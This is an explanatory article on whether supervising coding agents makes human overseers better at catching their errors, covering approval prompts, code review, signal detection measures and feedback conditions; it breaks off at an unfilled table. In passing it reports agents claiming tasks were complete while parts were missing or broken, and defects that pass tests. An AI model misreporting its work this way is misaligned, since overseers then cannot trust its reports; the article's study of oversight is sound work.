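# Learning through supervising AI agents: when practising oversight improves the overseer's skill

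## What supervising an agent involves and what practice could change

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses tools to carry out a task of several steps. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can open files, run commands and change what it finds. Programmers adopted agents early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for developers, in which 31% of respondents used agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

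The overseer is responsible for an agent's result and must notice and correct its errors. In software, this is usually the developer who handed over the task. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that half used agents every day, so many overseers get plenty of repetition. It is an open question whether that repetition makes them better at catching errors.

### What the agent does, and how it goes wrong

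A coding agent takes a description of a task, works out an approach, looks through the existing code, runs commands and edits several files (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026, *The Work Behind Delegation*). It often also runs tests, which are small programs that feed the new code a known input and compare the output with the expected one.

A visible failure is an error that makes a test fail or the program crash. A silent defect is an error in work that looks finished and passes the checks provided. Current agents still leave many silent defects. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) reports results for 11 models on tasks from 35 open-source projects. The average success rate was 60.7% for the tasks as stated, and 14.8% when the count also included defects that the task description had not mentioned. The projects' maintainers eventually found and fixed those defects, so the benchmark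 leaves out any that nobody has found yet.

Adding more automatic checks helps less than one might hope. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in daily use whose 4,286 tests kept passing during most of its silent failures. The most productive way to detect failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would. The paper's list of incidents favours failures that tests had missed, so it doesn't show how often tests are enough. Experienced users seem well aware of the problem. In a survey of 21 of them, reported in *Hedwig* (2026), the most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review, which 13 named.

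### Approving, watching and reviewing

An overseer can allow or refuse each action when the agent pauses and displays a request, for instance to run a command or change a file. Such requests matter because some harm never shows in the finished code. For example, a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password.

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The answers are self-reported and the sample was not meant to represent all developers, but both groups came from the same survey, and the comparison suggests that people who review code carefully do not necessarily review actions carefully. However, developers who inspected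 diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, less often approved four of the seven action types without close review.

An overseer can also watch the agent at work and interrupt. One of five practitioners interviewed by Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, described this as "observe step-by-step... interrupt early". Two other studies differ on how common it is. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 and found that they rarely watched, and only glanced when they did. The interviewers suspect this is because the tasks were small and finished quickly, leaving little to watch.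 Some survey respondents may also have ticked "watched and intervened" after only a quick glance.

Those 17 developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight. They differed widely in how closely they reviewed. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Each correction meant another review, since the agent might have changed something else. The developers coped by treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof of correctness, skimming, and trusting the agent on subjects they did not know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so the findings may strongly reflect its habits.

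Supervising an agent takes time and effort. One practitioner interviewed by Stolze and Strässle estimated that reviewing agent-written code took three to four times as long as generating it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

Developers also supervise before the agent starts, by setting limits on what it may touch and drafting plans with it. Park and colleagues observed 19 developers working on their own projects and had each draw a diagram of how they supervised. They then compared the diagrams with the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's cycle ends with a stage called Learn, in which the supervisor reflects on what happened before planning the next job. Park and colleagues'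 framework has seven stages (Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets), none of which is called Learn. The nearest seems to be Update Assets, where developers turn guidance they keep repeating into reusable instructions. That may well improve the agent's next attempt, but it won't necessarily improve the developer's own judgement.

### A billing function that ignores refunds

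A small example makes the options concrete. It comes from a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*; suppose that the same job came up in ordinary work. A club wants a function that adds up a member's charges. Approved charges count towards the balance, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent writes something like this:

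```
def balance(charges):
    total = 0
    for c in charges:
        if c.status == "approved":
            total += c.amount
    return total
```

The function adds up the approved charges but never subtracts refunds. The tests pass because they include only approved and cancelled charges.

The overseer can first guard against the defect before the agent has written anything. A member who pays 40 dollars and gets 40 back owes nothing. If the overseer works this out beforehand and adds it to the tests, the defect would cause a test to fail instead of going unnoticed.

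The approval requests come next. If the request to edit the billing file shows the new lines, the overseer could notice that none of them deals with refunds. The command to run the tests is harmless, and reading that request carefully will not reveal the error. An overseer who follows the agent's running commentary might notice that it mentions approved and cancelled charges but not refunds, though only if the commentary is that detailed.

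Then the agent reports that the function is complete and all tests pass. The overseer can read the code or try it, but trying it helps only with the right input. A test with a cancelled charge gives the correct answer, which may falsely reassure the overseer. A test with a charge of 40 and a refund of 40 returns 40, and the overseer must still recognise that the answer should be zero. If nobody does, the overseer approves the function, and members who got refunds will be billed for money they do not owe.

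This is a well-understood task, meaning one whose right answer can be established independently of the agent and of the overseer's opinion, in this case by arithmetic. When an agent delivers a five-year market forecast or a proposal for a research programme, no comparable check is available that day, and the overseer may not learn for years, if ever, whether approving it was a mistake.

### What repetition could change

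If the same overseer goes on to review several hundred functions, four things might change. They are easy to confuse because each can increase the number of errors caught.

Practice might make the overseer better at telling good work from bad, an ability known technically as sensitivity. A practised reviewer might quickly notice that code meant to handle three kinds of charge handles only one, and might send back more defective functions without sending back more sound ones.

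Practice might instead just make the overseer quicker to object. After one embarrassing billing error, someone could start rejecting any billing code that looks slightly odd. They would catch more errors but also reject more correct work, because their flagging threshold, the amount of suspicion they need before flagging an output, has fallen. The threshold can also rise gradually during a long run of good work, until the overseer lets nearly everything through.

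With practice, an overseer could learn to skip the agent's cheerful summary and go straight to the rules about money, or to ask which cases the tests leave out. But repetition can also lead to habituation, a decline in scrutiny after repeated uneventful approvals, and the overseer may then click through a request that displays the faulty lines. Knowing about the danger doesn't reliably help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier use might produce both the awareness and the habit.

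Finally, the overseer's knowledge of the subject might grow or fade. Here that includes how refunds work, what the club's rules say and how the rest of the billing system uses the balance. Close attention cannot replace this knowledge. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. The developer had reviewed every line and the code looked fine to them, but they admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go".

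Greater sensitivity, better-placed attention and deeper knowledge can make an overseer more discerning, but a lower flagging threshold cannot do so by itself. The three overlap, since sensitivity, or how well people tell good work from bad, depends partly on where they look and what they know. The distinction still matters because an overseer who looks in the wrong place needs different training from one who looks in the right place but does not understand what is there.

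### Two expectations

Practice should make supervisors better at spotting agents' mistakes. Someone who reads agents' code every day sees more mistakes, and more kinds of mistake, than someone who reads it once a month.

The opposite expectation, that supervising erodes skill, predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic control leaves a person to monitor the machinery and take over when something goes wrong. Diagnosing a fault requires knowing how the process behaves. But people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and this kind of knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". An operator who only monitors gets little of either, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one. Monitoring suffers too, because the operator has to know what correct behaviour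 looks like. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. The most successful systems, which need the fewest interventions, might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's argument drew on examples and earlier studies, not on a trial that followed supervisors over several years. It also fits coding agents imperfectly. A plant may run for months without trouble, whereas 41% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often met agents that claimed to have finished while parts were missing or broken. Bainbridge allowed for such cases, noting that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets a lot of practice in thinking about the process. But some defects raise no alarm, so overseers of agents may get ample practice with visible failures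 and very little with the errors that most need human review.

Practitioners disagree about whether reviewing agents' work builds skill. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, sampled 3,100 blog articles and discussion threads from 2025 and 2026, used language models to label the claims in them, and then built a theory of how those claims connect. One writer held that reviewing agents' work "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs". Another asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?", and others warned that skills decline when people stop writing code by hand. In the resulting theory, which accommodates all these views, people can learn from thorough review but not from rushed review, which leaves them less able to review well next time. Spending less time coding also weakens their reviewing skill, according to the theory.

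These are opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues say that they confirm none of the relationships in their theory, that their sources lean towards vocal early adopters and firms with something to sell, and that language models may have written some of the texts. The study shows what people believe and why, but not whether any reviewer's judgement has improved or worsened. Experienced people also worry about loss. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 users feared losing their own understanding of the code.

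Both expectations could be right about the same developer, who might get quicker at spotting a missing case while slowly forgetting how to design a billing system. Both also depend on feedback, which Bainbridge made a condition of learning and which people who hold the hopeful view tend to take for granted. An overseer who approves the faulty billing function has had another round of practice, but won't learn that the function was faulty unless a member complains and the complaint reaches the overseer.

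## How to measure whether an overseer has improved

Everyday supervision leaves little evidence of skill, because an approved function looks the same in a project's records whether or not it is faulty. To find out whether practice has helped, a tester has to give the overseer outputs whose faults the tester already knows, both before and after the practice, and count what the overseer flags.

### Preparing the outputs

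The test mixes defective and correct outputs in random order, and the overseer decides whether to flag each one. The correct outputs matter as much as the defective ones, because an overseer who flags everything would catch every defect.

Every test item needs a definite answer, which can be hard to arrange. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average price, the highest price and the weekend price respectively. A test question would have to specify the dates. In code, an item labelled correct may contain a defect nobody has noticed. An overseer who flags it will be marked as raising a false alarm, so a second person should check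 the items labelled correct as carefully as the defective ones.

Overseers should also say what is wrong with each output they flag, since a flag can be right by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to five language models that reviewed restaurant recommendations. In 98% of the cases where the models rejected a faulty recommendation, they correctly named the requirement it broke.

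Both tests should contain the same proportion of defects, because people who expect many defects may flag more readily. The tester should withhold the answers until all testing is over. Otherwise people learn from the first test, and nobody can separate that effect from the effect of the practice.

### Telling skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory is a standard way to measure sensitivity and the flagging threshold separately. Researchers have applied it to detecting lies and reading medical scans. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

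The theory assumes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion in the overseer. Defective outputs usually arouse more than correct ones, but not always, because some correct code looks odd and some defective code looks fine. If we plot how often each level of suspicion occurs, we get two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for defective outputs. The overseer flags any output whose level of suspicion exceeds their flagging threshold.

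Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. An overseer who flags defective and correct work equally often has a d′ of 0, which is no better than guessing.

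The position of the threshold is written c:

c = −(z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The value of c is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two curves. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means they flag readily.

Suppose practice raises an overseer's catch rate from 28% to 51%, figures chosen to resemble the change in silent defects resolved in the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Whether the overseer has become more skilled depends on the false-alarm rate.

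| | Before practice | After, false alarms steady | After, false alarms up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 28% | 51% | 51% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| z(catch rate) | −0.58 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.64 | −1.64 | −1.04 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.06 | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| Threshold c | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy if half the outputs are defective | 61.5% | 73% | 68% |
| Accuracy if one in ten is defective | 88.3% | 90.6% | 81.6% |

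If false alarms stay at 5%, d′ rises from about 1.06 to 1.67, which means the overseer has become better at telling good work from bad. If they rise to 15%, d′ does not change. The overseer has only become more suspicious, and could have got the same result on the first day by flagging more.

The value of c also falls in the middle column, although the overseer objects to correct work no more often than before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves when the curves move apart. A fall in c is therefore weak evidence that the overseer has become more suspicious, unless false alarms have also risen.

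Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, depends on both the overseer's skill and how suspicious they are. In the last column, accuracy rises from 61.5% to 68% on a test where half the outputs are defective, although sensitivity has not changed. If only one output in ten were defective, the same change would lower accuracy, because in every 1,000 outputs the more suspicious overseer would catch 23 more defects but send back 90 more sound outputs. That may be worthwhile if missing a defect has very serious consequences, but it is a change of policy that needs no training.

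Chen and colleagues gave five language-model reviewers longer and longer accounts of the checking behind each recommendation, without changing the recommendation or the evidence. Together, the models caught at least 99% of errors throughout. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, which nobody would have noticed from catch rates alone. People may not react to such accounts in the same way, but their catch rates wouldn't reveal a rise in wrong rejections either.

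An overseer who raises no false alarms has a false-alarm rate of 0%, for which z is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds half a flag to the count and one item to the total, so that no false alarms in 20 items becomes 0.5 out of 21, or about 2.4%. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. Testers can guard against this by asking overseers to rate their suspicion, say from 1 to 7, and calculating the catch and false-alarm rates at every cut-off.

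### What the measure shows about programmers

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each judged whether ten assertions written by language models were correct. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that a function's result must satisfy. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect assertions. Participants saw the function and a description of its purpose, and could assume that the function worked.

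The programmers caught 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26.1% of the correct ones. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3, so the programmers distinguished correct from incorrect assertions only weakly and leaned towards acceptance. The hardest item involved a function that returns a sorted list of the elements two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but failed when the first list contained duplicates. Only 10% of those who saw it realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

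The researchers then asked ten other programmers to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. Judgements were usually easier when people could compare the assertion with the description clause by clause. Twelve of the 50 judgements involved intuition, a feeling that the assertion was right or wrong without a systematic check, and seven of those were mistaken. People often worked through an example that would break the assertion, but mostly to confirm an existing suspicion. This suggests that practice could build the habit of trying to break assertions that look fine.

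Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or use of language models predicted accuracy, which is discouraging for the idea that overseers improve simply by doing more of the work. But the study compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as they practised. Each person also judged only about five incorrect assertions, so individual scores were very rough and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and concerned single short functions. Reviewing a current agent's work across several files could be harder and involve different kinds of error.

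### Comparing before and after

An overseer who sees the same outputs twice may remember the answers, so the second test needs new outputs. But if the new outputs are easier, overseers will seem to have improved even if they haven't. To prevent this, researchers can prepare two versions of the test and try them out on other people to make them about equally difficult. Half the overseers then take version A first and version B second, while the other half do the reverse, so that any remaining difference in difficulty cancels out across the group.

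Research on the browser game Bad News shows why a test of improvement should measure distrust separately from the ability to tell true from false. Players spread misinformation themselves to learn its tricks, and several studies reported that they afterwards trusted fake headlines less. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe a reanalysis of the earlier data in which, with two exceptions, players had become more distrustful of headlines in general but no better at telling true from false. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, found much the same in an experiment with a comparison group.

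One of the exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India, who got better at telling true headlines from false ones. However, they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the exercise with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for about half of them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, average discrimination was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Differences between the sets may have produced the earlier gain, but they don't fully explain it, because even the participants who saw the sets in the original order didn't improve. Each test also had only two true headlines and six false ones, so a single odd headline could sway the result.

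Even if the tester swaps versions, scores can change between the tests because people get used to the format, grow tired, or learn something at work. The tester therefore needs a randomly chosen comparison group that takes the same tests without the practice being studied. If the question is whether reviewing agents' work helps at all, this group can spend the practice time on other work. If the question is whether outcome feedback helps, the group should review the same outputs without being told the answers.

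In *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, Harries, Yang and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 154 students in medicine, social work and related fields to receive online training or to join an untrained comparison group. The students judged whether older people in written scenarios were at risk of financial abuse. Among the trained students, the catch rate rose from 67% to 85%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 44%. Without the comparison group, these results would look like a clear gain in skill.

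The untrained students caught 69% both times, but their false alarms fell from 44% to 33%. Harries and colleagues measured sensitivity with an index called A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. It rose by 0.05 in both groups, so on that measure the training changed only the trained students' readiness to report abuse. The researchers still thought this worthwhile, because professionals report too few cases.

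The result is less clear if we calculate d′ from each group's average rates. It then rises from about 0.67 to 1.19 with training and from 0.65 to 0.94 without, so training may have improved skill somewhat. Neither index is precise, because the second test had only five scenarios that counted as abuse. Those classifications also relied on expert opinion, so students could score better by agreeing with the experts even where the experts were wrong. The tester can avoid this last problem by using a well-understood task.

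Training can raise sensitivity in some tasks. In *The impacts of training on change deafness and build-up*, an experiment on noticing changes in sounds, trained listeners had an average sensitivity (d′) of 3.61, against 1.95 for untrained ones. The two groups also differed in their threshold for reporting a change, so skill and readiness to respond can change together. But hearing a change in a sound is very different from noticing that a function ignores refunds.

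Harries and colleagues gave their second test immediately after the training, when the advice was still fresh. An overseer has to use the skill weeks later, in the middle of other work. Giving both groups a third version of the test after several weeks without further practice would show how much of any gain remains. Testers who plan to give a third test should rotate all three versions among the overseers from the start.

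### How many items a test needs

Suppose a manager wants to know whether one overseer's catch rate has risen from 30% to 50%. Luck affects every score, so the manager needs enough defective items to distinguish a real change from a run of good guesses. By the usual standards, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of defective items required in each test is approximately:

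n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket represents how much the two scores vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the manager hopes to detect. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

Ten defective items are too few to show reliably whether one person has improved. An overseer whose detection rate has risen from 30% to 50% will still score no higher on the second test about 24% of the time. An overseer whose rate has stayed at 30% will, by luck, catch at least two more defects on the second test about 23% of the time. A manager who promoted people for gaining two points would therefore promote many who had not improved.

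Measuring false alarms requires a separate set of correct outputs. By the same formula, telling a 5% false-alarm rate from 15% takes about 137 of them, which, with the 90 defective outputs, makes 227 items per test. Kaufman and colleagues found that people took 133.5 seconds on average to judge one assertion. At that pace, the test would take more than eight hours. Participants in their pilot study began to lose attention after ten items, so a full test for one overseer would have to be split into many short sessions. Reviewing an agent's changes to a whole project would take far longer than judging one assertion.

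The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. If 15 of the functions leave out refunds, an overseer who has learned to look for refunds will probably catch all 15, so the tester learns little more from the 15 than from one. A good test therefore needs many kinds of defect as well as many items.

Testing whether a training programme works on average is easier than testing whether one overseer has improved, because individual luck partly cancels out across a group, but the group must be large enough. Seabrooke and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a fairly small average change of 0.3 standard deviations. A company with a dozen overseers could detect only a large improvement, and even then it would know much more about the group than about any one overseer.

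### Confidence, approvals and time

Asking overseers how confident they are is easier than testing them properly, but confidence is a poor guide to skill. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was correct or incorrect and whether people judged it rightly or wrongly. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required made people more confident than no comment at all (4.25 against 3.99), but not more accurate.

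Better displays can have the same effect. After their early observations, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface for reviewing the web-browsing agent's work. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight completed tasks, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and tasks across participants.

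With the new interface, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the time per judgement fell from 233 to 221 seconds. All three differences could be due to chance because there were so few participants. The clearest change was in people's confidence when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, which rose from 3.64 to 4.82, though the margin of error only just excluded zero. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 errors with either interface, and that the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. So the new interface may have made people surer of their mistakes, and there is no sign that it helped them catch more errors.

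Approval rates are even harder to interpret, because they depend on the agent as well as the overseer. Before practice, the overseer in the worked case catches 28% of defects and flags 5% of correct work. If 30% of the agent's outputs are defective, this overseer approves 88% of them all. If a new model reduces the defective share to 10%, the same overseer approves 93%, with no change in skill or threshold. Habituation would also raise the approval rate, so rising approval rates in real code review do not show whether reviewers are getting better or worse.

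Time spent reviewing is also an ambiguous measure of skill. Kaufman and colleagues found that people spent an average of 123.0 seconds on an incorrect assertion when they caught the error and 97.1 seconds when they missed it, so some misses may come from stopping too soon. But comments also made people slower without making them more accurate. A quick overseer may be experienced enough to go straight to the risky lines, or may be bored and no longer reading. Only their catch and false-alarm rates would show which.

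## How to tell whether a task can teach its overseer

Some kinds of supervision offer so little to learn from that people are unlikely to improve however long they do them. Someone who plans to train overseers can often spot this by looking at the task, before running the many hours of testing needed to measure improvement properly. Psychologists have long studied when experience improves judgement and when it only makes people more confident, and much of what they found applies to supervising an agent.

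### Cues, and the chance to learn them

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must provide valid cues, meaning observable signs that are reliably connected with whatever the person is trying to judge. The person must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement.

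The billing function that ignores refunds contains a valid cue, because the overseer can see before approving it that the code leaves out part of the description. Other defects leave no cue in the code. Suppose an agent writes a currency converter that gets its rates from an outside service, which sometimes returns last week's rates. The code would look the same if the service were reliable. Practice might teach an overseer to check outside services, but nobody could learn to spot this defect by reading the code.

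A cue can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because good play improves a player's chances, even though it doesn't win every hand. They place long-term political forecasting at the other extreme, where experts have so few reliable cues that experience barely helps. Good feedback cannot make up for a lack of reliable cues. Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that nobody can become expert at predicting a fair coin, because there is nothing to learn.

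Rare errors are harder to classify. Kahneman and Klein describe spotting the few loans that will go unpaid as a low-validity task because defaults are uncommon. But a missing refund rule is an equally clear sign of a defect whether one function in two is defective or one in fifty, so rarity there mainly limits how many examples the overseer sees.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals are often skilled at one part of a job and not at another, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud poorly. An overseer might become good at spotting missing cases without learning to spot problems with outside services, so it makes sense to ask about each kind of defect separately.

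Even where valid cues exist, people may not pick them up. Psychologists have studied this in experiments where a person tries, over a series of trials, to predict an outcome from one or more unreliable cues (*Cue Probability Learning*, 2022). In 1980, Berndt Brehmer, who led a large programme of this research, compared learning from experience with learning in the laboratory or from a teacher. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise his three reasons why experience is harder to learn from: people may not know that there is anything to learn, they may not know what it is if they do, and they often cannot tell whether they have learned it.

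All three difficulties can affect an overseer. If nobody reports a problem with the functions the overseer approved, the overseer has no reason to think they need to learn anything. If a member complains about a bill, the overseer knows something went wrong, but the lesson might be about refunds, billing code in general or the tests. Suppose the overseer decides to read the tests more carefully and hears no complaints for two months. They may have improved, or the agent may have written no faulty billing code in that time.

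### Experience that matches the job

People learn in one situation and use what they learned in another. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls a learning environment kind when the information in the two situations matches closely, and wicked when it does not. A kind environment can still be noisy, as long as the mismatches are random. Predictions may be less accurate in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones, so an overseer needs valid cues as well as a kind environment.

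Their opening example is a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was known for recognising typhoid fever before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues and predicted the disease, and he was always right because his hands were spreading it from one patient to the next. Each correct prediction made him more confident in his method.

Hogarth and colleagues distinguish several kinds of mismatch. The most relevant one for overseers arises when people learn from only a filtered subset of the cases they will have to judge. Suppose an agent's billing code contains as many errors that undercharge members as errors that overcharge them. Overcharged members complain, but undercharged members mostly don't. An overseer who learns from complaints will become alert to overcharging and may never notice the undercharging. Reviewing another thousand functions wouldn't correct this,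 because the complaints would be of the same kind.

An overseer's own actions can also distort what they learn. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and serves them better. If better service brings better tips, his predictions will come true even if he has no talent for judging customers. An overseer who thinks the agent often makes mistakes with dates may spend an hour testing date code and five minutes on everything else. They will find more defects in the date code, even if defects are equally common elsewhere.

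The waiter could test his belief by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well, but he might lose money. The overseer could give a random selection of unsuspicious code the same hour of testing. This would take time, and Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people will make such sacrifices even when they understand the problem.

Much learning is tacit, and people are typically unaware and uncritical of the conditions in which it takes place (Hogarth and Soyer, 2016). Asking overseers whether their work is teaching them anything is therefore unreliable.

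### The arithmetic of missing feedback

In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth asked how people could remain confident in poor judgement, given evidence that clinicians' predictions were often little or no better than chance. One reason is that people often get feedback on only some of their decisions. An employer sees how the people they hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. The people hired may also do well because most applicants were good or because the firm trained them, and the employer may take credit for choosing wisely. Using a formal model, Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions in which people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgement.

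The feedback an overseer gets is also incomplete, but in a different way. When they flag a defective output and say what is wrong, someone usually investigates and confirms the defect, but when they approve one, they find out only if it later causes trouble that someone traces back to them.

Suppose an overseer reviews 200 outputs, of which 10 are defective. They catch 3 and miss 7, and about a quarter of the misses, or 1.75 on average, surface later. From what the overseer can see, there were 4.75 defects:

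apparent catch rate = 3 / (3 + 1.75) ≈ 63%

true catch rate = 3 / 10 = 30%

In this invented example, the overseer appears to catch nearly two-thirds of defects but actually catches less than a third. Whenever every catch is counted and some misses are not, the apparent catch rate will be too high, and luck can raise it further. If each miss independently has a one-in-four chance of surfacing, there is about a 13% chance that none of the seven misses will surface, and the overseer will appear to have caught every defect.

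The apparent rate is also a poor guide to improvement. Suppose a quarter of misses surface. If the overseer's true catch rate rose from 30% to 50%, the apparent rate would rise from 63% to 80%. But if the true rate stayed at 30% and the share of misses that surface fell to a tenth, the apparent rate would rise to 81%. That share could fall because fewer people use the code, or because a new agent makes subtler mistakes.

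Now suppose that someone checks all 200 outputs thoroughly and finds that the overseer also flagged 10 of the 190 correct ones.

| | What the overseer sees | What full checking shows |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 3 | 3 |
| Defects missed | About 2 | 7 |
| Catch rate | About 63% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | Often unknown | 5.3% |
| Share of approvals that were mistakes | About 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Sensitivity d′ | Cannot be calculated | About 1.1 |

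The false-alarm rate is often unknown because the agent may rewrite a flagged output, and nobody checks whether the original was correct. An overseer who objects to correct code can then take the rewrite as proof that the objection was justified.

The overseer hears about trouble from fewer than one in a hundred approved outputs, but most of this apparent success comes from the agent, which got 95% of the outputs right. Someone who approved all 200 outputs without reading them would hear about trouble from only 1.25%. The difference is so small that an overseer who gradually stopped reading might not notice any change in the feedback.

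Full checking also provides better lessons. Suppose five of the seven missed defects were cases that the description mentioned but the code left out, and the two that surfaced were crashes on unusual input. An overseer who saw only the crashes would learn to try unusual input, but one who saw all seven defects would learn to first compare the code with the description, clause by clause.

Checking every output takes a lot of work, but checking a small sample may not reveal much. If someone thoroughly checked a random 40 of the 187 outputs the overseer approved, they would find 1.5 of the seven misses on average, with about an 18% chance of finding none. A random sample still has an important advantage over waiting for complaints, because it is just as likely to include defects that nobody would report.

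### Questions to ask about a task

Before relying on a supervision task to train anyone, a manager can ask:

- Do defects leave cues that the overseer can see before deciding?
- Is the task well understood, so that someone can establish whether an output was right?
- Does the overseer find out about all outputs, or only about those they flagged and those that caused trouble?
- How soon do they find out?
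- Do they also learn which cue they missed?

The delay matters because the overseer keeps working in the meantime. If a complaint about refunds takes three months to arrive and the overseer reviews ten functions a day, they will have reviewed about 600 more functions with the same blind spot. By then they may also have forgotten what they looked at in the faulty function and why it seemed fine.

The last question matters because a verdict alone may change little. An overseer who hears only that "the billing was wrong" has to guess at the cause. They would know what to look for next time if they were told that "the description mentions refunds and the code never subtracts them". Kahneman and Klein recount that Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless,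 yet he still felt that he understood each candidate. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that an overseer could accept a poor overall score and still trust their impression of the next output.

These questions are more useful for finding tasks that are unlikely to teach much, and for identifying which part of a task needs to change, than for confirming that someone will learn. Kahneman and Klein note that talent, motivation and the type of practice also matter.

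### Three jobs compared

One overseer might review functions with complete tests, another summaries of scientific literature, and a third research plans. Complete tests cover every requirement, which is rare in practice but makes the comparison clearer.

| | Function with complete tests | Literature summary | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|
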